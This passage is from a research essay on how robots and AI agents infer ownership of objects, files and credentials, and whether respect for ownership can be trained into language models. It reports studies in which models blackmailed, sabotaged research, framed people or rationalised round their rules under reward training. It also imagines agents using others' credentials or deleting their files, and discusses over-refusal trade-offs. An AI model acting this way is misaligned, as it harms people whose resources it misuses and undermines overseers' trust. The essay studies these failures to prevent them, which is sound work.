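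Hashimoto and colleagues label the most-recent-user rule with Tan's name, but it omits the rules, permissions and corrections in Tan's older system, so its score is weak evidence of how that system would have performed.

COIN is supposed to be especially good at telling borrowers from owners. Non-owners sometimes used 15 of the objects, and COIN got nearly all of these right, while the most-frequent-user rule got 11. But all 12 of that rule's mistakes across the 34 objects came from leaving out a co-owner, which a rule that names only one person can't avoid. It never named a non-owner, because the most frequent user of each object in this home was always one of its owners. Ana's bicycle, which Cara rides to work every day, would have been a much harder case.

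### Which question to ask

ActOwL is designed to let a robot learn who owns what with fewer questions by choosing informative ones. A language model first sorts the objects into shared and individually owned, and the robot asks only about the individually owned ones. A statistical model then connects owners with the position, type, colour, size and shape of their things. For each possible question, it calculates the information gain, which is the expected reduction in uncertainty about ownership overall. Asking about one red cup in a cluster of red objects may be more informative than asking about an isolated object, because the answer may also settle who owns other objects in the cluster.

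The method worked well in a simulated home with 12 objects, where each person's things lay together and were the same colour. In a home with 20 objects, the language model classed boxes as shared although people owned them. Because this sorting determined which questions the robot could ask, the robot never asked about the boxes, which made the mistake hard to correct. A version without the sorting step did better.

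Hashimoto and colleagues also ran ActOwL in their own laboratory, with seven people and 48 objects. Choosing questions by information gain worked only slightly better than choosing them at random, because the researchers' laptops and bottles looked much alike. The team entered the objects' positions and descriptions by hand, so the trial did not test whether a robot could gather this information.

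Questions also take up people's time. In *EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), 18 people tidied a simulated home while a robot watched through their smart glasses and asked about their belongings. Eleven preferred being asked during the task to being asked afterwards or deciding for themselves what to teach the robot. Others found the interruptions annoying enough to want the questions left until later.

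*COOL* (Huber, Hammele and Pirk, October 2026) describes a system that infers ownership without asking questions. After watching three hours of a sitcom, the system answered 30 questions about who owned what with 84% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 50% when the researchers scrambled half of the identities it had assigned to the characters. In an office, a four-legged robot using COOL reached the right object in at least nine of ten runs on each of four tasks that involved ownership. The system can also answer that an object is shared or that its owner is unknown. Huber and colleagues acknowledge that it may still need to ask about things that are borrowed or briefly handled.

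### How the cues compare with children's

The systems rely on rather different evidence from children.

| Cue | Children | Tan's system | COIN | ActOwL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who had it first | Yes, in many places | No | No | No |
| Who made it | Yes | No | No | No |
| Gift, loan or theft | Mostly by age five | No | No | No |
| Who refuses permission | From about three and a half | Only that someone does | No | No |
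| Where it is | Yes, especially whose land | Yes | Yes, from nearby things | Yes |
| Who uses it | Weakly | Most recent use | How often and how recently | No |
| What kind of thing it is | Yes | Colour only | Yes, with residents' roles | Yes, with appearance |
| Being told | Increasingly from three to five | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Most of the robots' cues are usual effects of ownership, such as people keeping their things near them and using them more than others do. The children's cues include events that create or transfer ownership, such as finding a shell or receiving a birthday present. The difference matters most just after a transfer. If Ana gives Ben the tervick, the usage record will suggest that it is Ana's until Ben has used it for some time. If she only lends it to him for a year, the record will eventually suggest that it is his. COIN's summaries sort actions into types such as using,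 placing, moving and cleaning. A robot could add giving and lending, but it would then need to tell them apart when it saw one person hand something to another.

For some purposes, the robots' cues are at least as good as children's. Children use first possession and labour in stories that reveal little else, whereas a household robot may have months of observations. In a home where people mostly use their own things, counting how often each person uses an object is a sensible way to start.

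### What known owners leave out

In the COIN experiment, Hashimoto and colleagues decided who owned each object, so every ownership question had a correct answer. That is reasonable for a first test, but it leaves out the woven rabbit, the donated piano and the cottage, which are hard cases because people disagree about who owns them, often without noticing. A robot that asks one partner whose piano it is and records the answer as settled may have recorded only one side of a disagreement.

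COIN's robot also had reliable background information and a complete record of use, and ActOwL assumes that every answer is accurate and consistent. Nobody tested how either system performs when a resident lies, guesses or makes a claim that another resident disputes. *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models as household robots in 750 simulated episodes. All of them did worst in the set built around several people, especially when residents' requests conflicted. These conflicts were not specifically about property, but the results suggest that ownership disputes would be difficult too.

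Most of the experiments also only test whether a system can name the owner or find the object. Only Tan's system has rules about what a robot may do with other people's things. A cutoff that allows one error in five may be acceptable for fetching a cup, since Mary can return Tom's cup if the robot brings it to her by mistake, but not for throwing one away. Tan's threshold could be stricter for actions that cannot be undone, while COIN's cutoff does not depend on what the robot is about to do.

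Asking the owner could also prevent an agent's mistakes with files, but COIN's approach would not scale as it stands. At its rate of 28 questions for 34 objects, an agent would have to ask more than 8,000 questions about a shared drive with 10,000 files. It could ask only about the files it is about to delete, but it would still have to work out that the person to ask is Ana, not whoever gave the order.

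## Whether respect for ownership can be trained into language models

An agent will not ask Ana about her spreadsheet unless it first considers that the spreadsheet might be hers. One way to make agents consider this is to train respect for ownership into the model itself. The case for doing so rests on four premises:

1. Models already judge ownership roughly as people do.
2. Training can make those judgements govern what an agent does.
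3. Human judgements are the right ones to teach.
4. What a model learns about toys and necklaces carries over to files, credentials, computing time and data.

Nobody appears to have trained a language model specifically on ownership and then observed how it behaves as an agent, so most of the evidence comes from training on other principles.

### Judging as people do

On average, models' answers on COAT were about as close to people's answers as people's were to each other, but models and people differed widely on some cases. For example, models gave more than half of the cottage to the person who had moved in. An agent that judged ownership the same way might decide that a folder belongs to Ben because he has looked after it for years, even though Ana created it and never gave it up.

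This matters less for an agent than it would for a judge, because the agent usually has to decide only whether somebody other than its user has a serious claim, not who wins. If a model gives Ana 45 points out of 100, it has identified such a claim, which is reason enough to check with her before deleting the folder. The models' tendency to give every claimant some points could even be useful here, as long as the agent doesn't dismiss Ana's claim because she got less than half. Current models' judgements are therefore probably good enough for noticing claims, but it is harder to tell whether those judgements affect what the agent does.

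### Turning judgement into conduct

The most encouraging evidence comes from efforts to stop Claude models from behaving badly under pressure. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) put Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where an agent could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The model did one of these things in 22% of runs. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15%. When the example answers also included reasoning about the ethics of the situation, the rate fell to about 3%.

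The researchers also trained the model on conversations in which the AI only gave advice, to a user who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting round oversight. Three million tokens of these conversations did as well as 85 million tokens of near-copies of the test, which had brought the rate down to about 1%. The quality of the advice mattered, since the rate was 19% when the researchers left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's principles.

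This is the best support for the idea that teaching a model judgement can change how it acts, because the model was trained only to give advice and then tested on its actions. If the same is true of ownership, training a model to discuss who should keep a carved bird might make it more careful with Ana's spreadsheet.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Anthropic's principles and on stories about admirable AIs, which cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a related experiment, the benefits of such documents lasted through reinforcement learning, which scores a model's attempts and adjusts the model to make high-scoring ones more likely. However, the reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged.

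OpenAI had less success with a similar method. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested a model similar to o4-mini that had read 230,000 documents about AIs choosing the right action and why they avoided the alternative, and had then gone through reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning. In tests of agents, which included chances to break rules secretly and to cheat on impossible coding tasks, it did no better on average than a model that had skipped the documents. It did better on a blackmail test, so the two companies' results do not entirely contradict each other. Their experiments also differed in two ways. OpenAI deliberately left out later safety training, and its documents were about AIs in general, while Anthropic's described the model's own intended character. Either difference could explain why OpenAI's results were weaker.

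A small amount of contrary training can undo this kind of teaching. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about an invented charter for choosing ships, which sometimes required passing over the cheapest option. They then gave the models 8,192 worked examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, one model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit over the charter reduced this to 13%, but in conversation the model still endorsed the charter about as often as before. Similarly, a model could still say that Ana's files are hers after learning to delete them.

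Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested what happens when later rewards directly oppose a model's principles. They taught gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with published weights, a short constitution that included a rule against helping people cause serious harm. Then they rewarded it for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. The original model gave harmful answers to 8% of such requests at first and 82% after 60 steps of training. Models taught the constitution had reached 60% by then and caught up by step 120.

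The constitution did change how the models reasoned. Before 92% of their harmful answers, they argued that their rules didn't apply, for example because a shiv is "just a small weapon". The original model did so before 34% of its harmful answers. An agent that earns rewards by finishing tasks with other people's credentials might similarly learn to argue that a token looks abandoned or that its owner wouldn't mind.

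Khursheed and colleagues found little difference between constitutions that gave reasons for the rules and one that didn't, which seems to contradict the results with Claude. But the only reasons given were that the constitution assigned the rules or that following them served American interests, and neither explains why harming people is wrong. Explaining what Ana loses when somebody deletes her work might do better, though Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their own methods would still work if a model were rewarded for cheating.

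Another approach is to train directly on people's moral judgements. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, trained a model called Delphi on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations, for example that helping a friend is good but helping a friend spread fake news is bad. On new examples, Delphi matched the human labels 92.8% of the time, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4. Delphi only answers questions, but other researchers have used it to steer agents in text-based games away from harmful actions. Because a separate program applies the moral judgements in those games, its success doesn't show that training an agent on such judgements would change the agent's own conduct.

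A separate checker might still work for catching ownership violations. If developers don't reward the checker for finishing the task, its training gives it no incentive to allow the use of somebody else's token.

These experiments show that training on principles can change conduct, sometimes greatly, but the change is fragile if later training rewards the opposite. Developers would therefore have to make sure that agents never earn rewards by using things they had no permission to use, which is difficult when an automatic check measures only whether the task is finished. Good results on one test also don't guarantee good conduct elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever blackmailed anyone after training on near-copies of the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations more often than later models. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) lists sabotaging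 code and assisting fraud among the newer failures.

### What developers' rules say about other people's things

The principles that developers now write for their models partly address this issue. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) defines Claude's "principals" as the people and organisations whose instructions Claude should act on: Anthropic, the businesses that build products on Claude, and users. If Ben tells Claude to free up space on the shared drive, Ben is a principal and Ana is not, but Claude should still take her interests and wellbeing into account.

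Suppose Ana has written "please keep this" at the top of her spreadsheet. Under the constitution, Claude should treat instructions it finds in documents as information, not commands. This protects users from instructions that strangers plant in web pages or emails. Claude can still take Ana's wishes into account, because her note is good evidence that she still wants the file.

Under Anthropic's constitution, a business can also let its users change Claude's behaviour only as far as the business itself could. Similarly, Ben could not give Cara more rights over the bicycle than Ana had given him. But the constitution's limit concerns authority over Claude, and Ben may have full authority over his agent without having any over Ana's files.

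OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), the published rules for how its models should behave, addresses a closely related mistake, in which an assistant asked to clean up a desktop deletes all the files. To avoid such mistakes, the assistant should consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, ask clarifying questions where appropriate, control side effects and stay within bounds. *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that OpenAI expects agents to fill in missing details themselves.

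Both companies tell their models to ask when a request is unclear. This works well when the files belong to the user, but less well on a shared drive. Ben's order to delete the spreadsheet may be clear and he may mean it, but it is uncertain whether he is entitled to have it deleted, and asking him to clarify may not resolve that.

### Human rules that could mislead an agent

Even if training reliably shaped behavior, developers would still have to decide what to teach. The rules people use to decide who owns toys and shells can give wrong answers when an agent applies them to its own situation.

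An agent could misapply the rule of first possession. For example, an agent that finds an access token in a public folder might reason that it can use the token because it found it. Children let the finder keep a shell, but nobody owned the shell before. The token had been issued to someone, who therefore had it first. The rule favors the agent only if the agent ignores what happened before it found the token. This is a realistic danger, because on COAT, models favored the finders of lost objects more than people did.

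The labour rule can also mislead. If an agent rewrites most of Ana's report for Ben, the rule gives Ben a claim to the result. Adults are more cautious than the rule suggests, as their support for the man who started the shelf showed. Models may be less cautious, since the value of the material affected their answers less. Unlike grass or gold, a file can be copied, so the agent can save its version separately and leave Ana's original alone.

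An agent that infers ownership from access misapplies the rule about control, because it misses the distinction preschoolers make between refusing permission and merely keeping others from using something. Even the correct rule, that whoever decides permission is the owner, can mislead on a computer, where an administrator often decides who may open other people's files.

People also favour themselves when judging their own disputes, as some adults did when Noles and Keil put them in the role of the thief. Developers should therefore collect judgements about other people's disputes rather than ask people what they would keep themselves.

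Training on a large crowd's judgements also has problems. Delphi learned mainly from educated white Americans, and it wrongly said that eating with the left hand is normal in India. Jiang and colleagues also tested it on about 8,000 statements that a particular group has a human right, such as poor people's right to own property. It got 1.3% of them wrong, most often for groups such as poor and homeless people. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a response to an early version of Delphi, criticises its data for mixing moral judgements with medical and religious advice, such as that drinking soy milk is bad if you are allergic to soy. Data on ownership could similarly mix judgements about who owns something with sympathy for a finder in need.

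Jiang and colleagues' answer is to combine people's judgements with explicit principles that correct their biases. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) mentions another proposal, to align AI systems with the norms that suit their roles instead of with people's preferences. This seems the better target for an agent. A person who finds an umbrella may have some claim to it, but an employee who comes across a colleague's password at work has no claim to it, and an agent's position is much more like the employee's.

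Role norms vary from place to place. Anagnou and Salge cite a survey of more than 300 Indian villages in which crop-sharing terms between landowners and labourers were nearly uniform within each village but differed between villages, even similar ones. Offices may differ just as much over whether anyone can clear old files off a shared drive. A model could learn from ordinary human judgements to recognise when somebody may have a claim, but it would need the local rules to determine what it is allowed to do.

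### Files, credentials, computing time and data

COAT's disputes mainly concern everyday objects, and Xiao and colleagues call for tests with digital resources. Children extend ownership to things they can't touch gradually. In the research that Nancekivell and colleagues review, children apply principles of physical ownership to ideas from about age six, for instance by treating the first person to have an idea as its owner. By nine, they reason much as adults do about an owner's rights over digital files, years after most of them understand gifts and thefts of toys. Nancekivell and colleagues suspect that children need experience making decisions about files and personal information before they treat these as property.

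A language model has read a great deal about computers, so it may not need the same experience. But digital resources differ from toys in ways that could weaken the lesson. Billy loses his bus when John takes it, but Ana still has her access token when an agent uses it, and she may never notice. A model that had learned to avoid causing other people losses might still use the token, whereas one that had learned to get permission before using other people's things would leave it alone. Computing time is more like food, because an agent that runs its job in Ana's reserved slot on a shared machine cannot give the slot back.

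Personal data is harder still, because people disagree about who owns it. In the study of Sally and the computer game, even many of the older children said that her personal information belonged to the game. Nancekivell and colleagues suggest that some children may think Sally gave the information away, while others may think that personal information, like a body part, can't be given away. Younger children who answered "Sally" may instead have chosen her simply because she had the information first in the story.

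An agent that handles a customer list would therefore do better to ask what the customers agreed to than who owns the list. A customer who gives a shop an address for delivery has not agreed to let an agent pass it to another company, even if the shop owns the database. Training on examples about toys can teach this if many of them involve loans or limited permissions, since a child who lends a toy for the afternoon also agrees to only one use.

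The training experiments give mixed evidence on how far such lessons would generalize. Training on advice in conversations changed what Claude did as an agent, which is a large step. But when Baines and colleagues described seven rules in documents and gave worked examples of only five, the models learned the other two poorly. The documents raised adherence to those two from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. A general concern for other people's things may therefore extend to computers more easily than a specific rule, such as that a reserved slot belongs to whoever booked it. The two experiments used different models and measures, so this is only a guess. Including digital examples in the training would be safer.

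### Permissions and questions instead

Some engineers would avoid relying on trained judgement at all. They think the people running an agent should list exactly what it may touch, have the computer block everything else, and make the agent ask if it needs more. A block doesn't depend on the model's reasoning, so even an agent that concludes Ana wouldn't mind can't delete a file the block protects. This is a considerable advantage, given how easily the models in Khursheed and colleagues' experiments reasoned their way round their rules.

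But permissions seldom match what owners have agreed to. Ben's login may let him delete every file on the shared drive because the office trusts him not to, and an agent using his login could delete them too but may not have his restraint. The gym's booking system didn't check who cancelled a reservation. Detailed written rules don't solve this either, because cases come up that their authors didn't foresee. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, generated more than 300,000 requests that set a developer's stated principles against each other and found thousands of contradictions and ambiguities.

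Questions fill some of the gaps, but COIN asked almost as many questions as there were objects, and people who have to approve every step will probably start approving without reading the requests. A question also helps only if it goes to the right person.

Blocks should come first wherever somebody can specify them in advance, especially for credentials and irreversible deletions. Trained judgement is most useful in the remaining cases, because an agent has to suspect that a file is Ana's before it can ask her. If the judgement is wrong, a block or a backup limits the damage. Trained judgement then only has to supplement permissions rather than replace them, and present models may already be close to good enough for that.

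### A study that could decide

A single training study could test most of the argument. Researchers would build simulated offices in which agents do ordinary work with files, credentials, reserved computing time and customer data. Each resource would have an owner the agent could identify from clues such as a file's history, a handover message or a record of who grants permission. In some tasks, the quickest route would use something that belongs to someone other than the user. Each of these tasks would be paired with a version in which the same thing belongs to the user or its owner has agreed to its use.

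Such pairs should also make good training material. Delphi learned more from a training set that included examples with added context, such as "speaking loudly in a library", than from one seven times as large that had only bare examples, such as "speaking".

The researchers would train copies of one model on equal amounts of different material:

- ordinary office tasks that have nothing to do with other people's property;
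- examples of agents leaving other people's resources alone;
- the same examples with an explanation of why the owner's permission matters;
- conversations that give advice about toys, necklaces and borrowed bicycles, with no computers in them.

Comparing the second and third groups would show whether reasons help. The advice group would show whether lessons about physical things carry over. An untrained copy with strict permissions and instructions to ask when in doubt would represent the rival view.

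A study could leave one ownership cue out of all the training examples and then test the model on it. For instance, the model might never see a handover message change the owner of a file during training, and the test would include many such messages. If the model recognized the new owner, it would have learned more than a list of cases. Researchers should repeat the study with a different cue held out each time, because some cues may be easy to pick up from the model's earlier training.

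They would measure answers and conduct separately, by asking one copy of the agent whose file it is and giving another copy the task. They would also count how often the agent refused legitimate work or asked a needless question, because an agent that never deleted anything would keep Ana's files safe but be useless to Ben. In *Constitutional adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) show that developers can adjust this trade-off. They stored the effect of training on a constitution in a small add-on to a model and could turn it up or down. Turning it up made the model more resistant to misuse but also made it refuse more harmless requests. The fairest comparison would therefore set every method to refuse the same share of legitimate tasks, say 2%, and then measure how often each one misused other people's resources.

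The study would need about 435 tasks for each method to distinguish a misuse rate of 10% from one of 5% with the usual statistical reliability.

Finally, the researchers would train the successful models further on tasks that reward only completion, and make a small fraction of those tasks, such as 2%, easier to finish with someone else's credentials. If the models started using the credentials while still correctly identifying their owner, the original training would have taught them about ownership without making them dependable. If they still left the credentials alone, handled the held-out cue correctly and did nearly all of Ben's legitimate work, that would be strong evidence for training. The evidence would be weaker if the untrained copy with strict permissions did equally well, because developers could get the same protection without changing the model.
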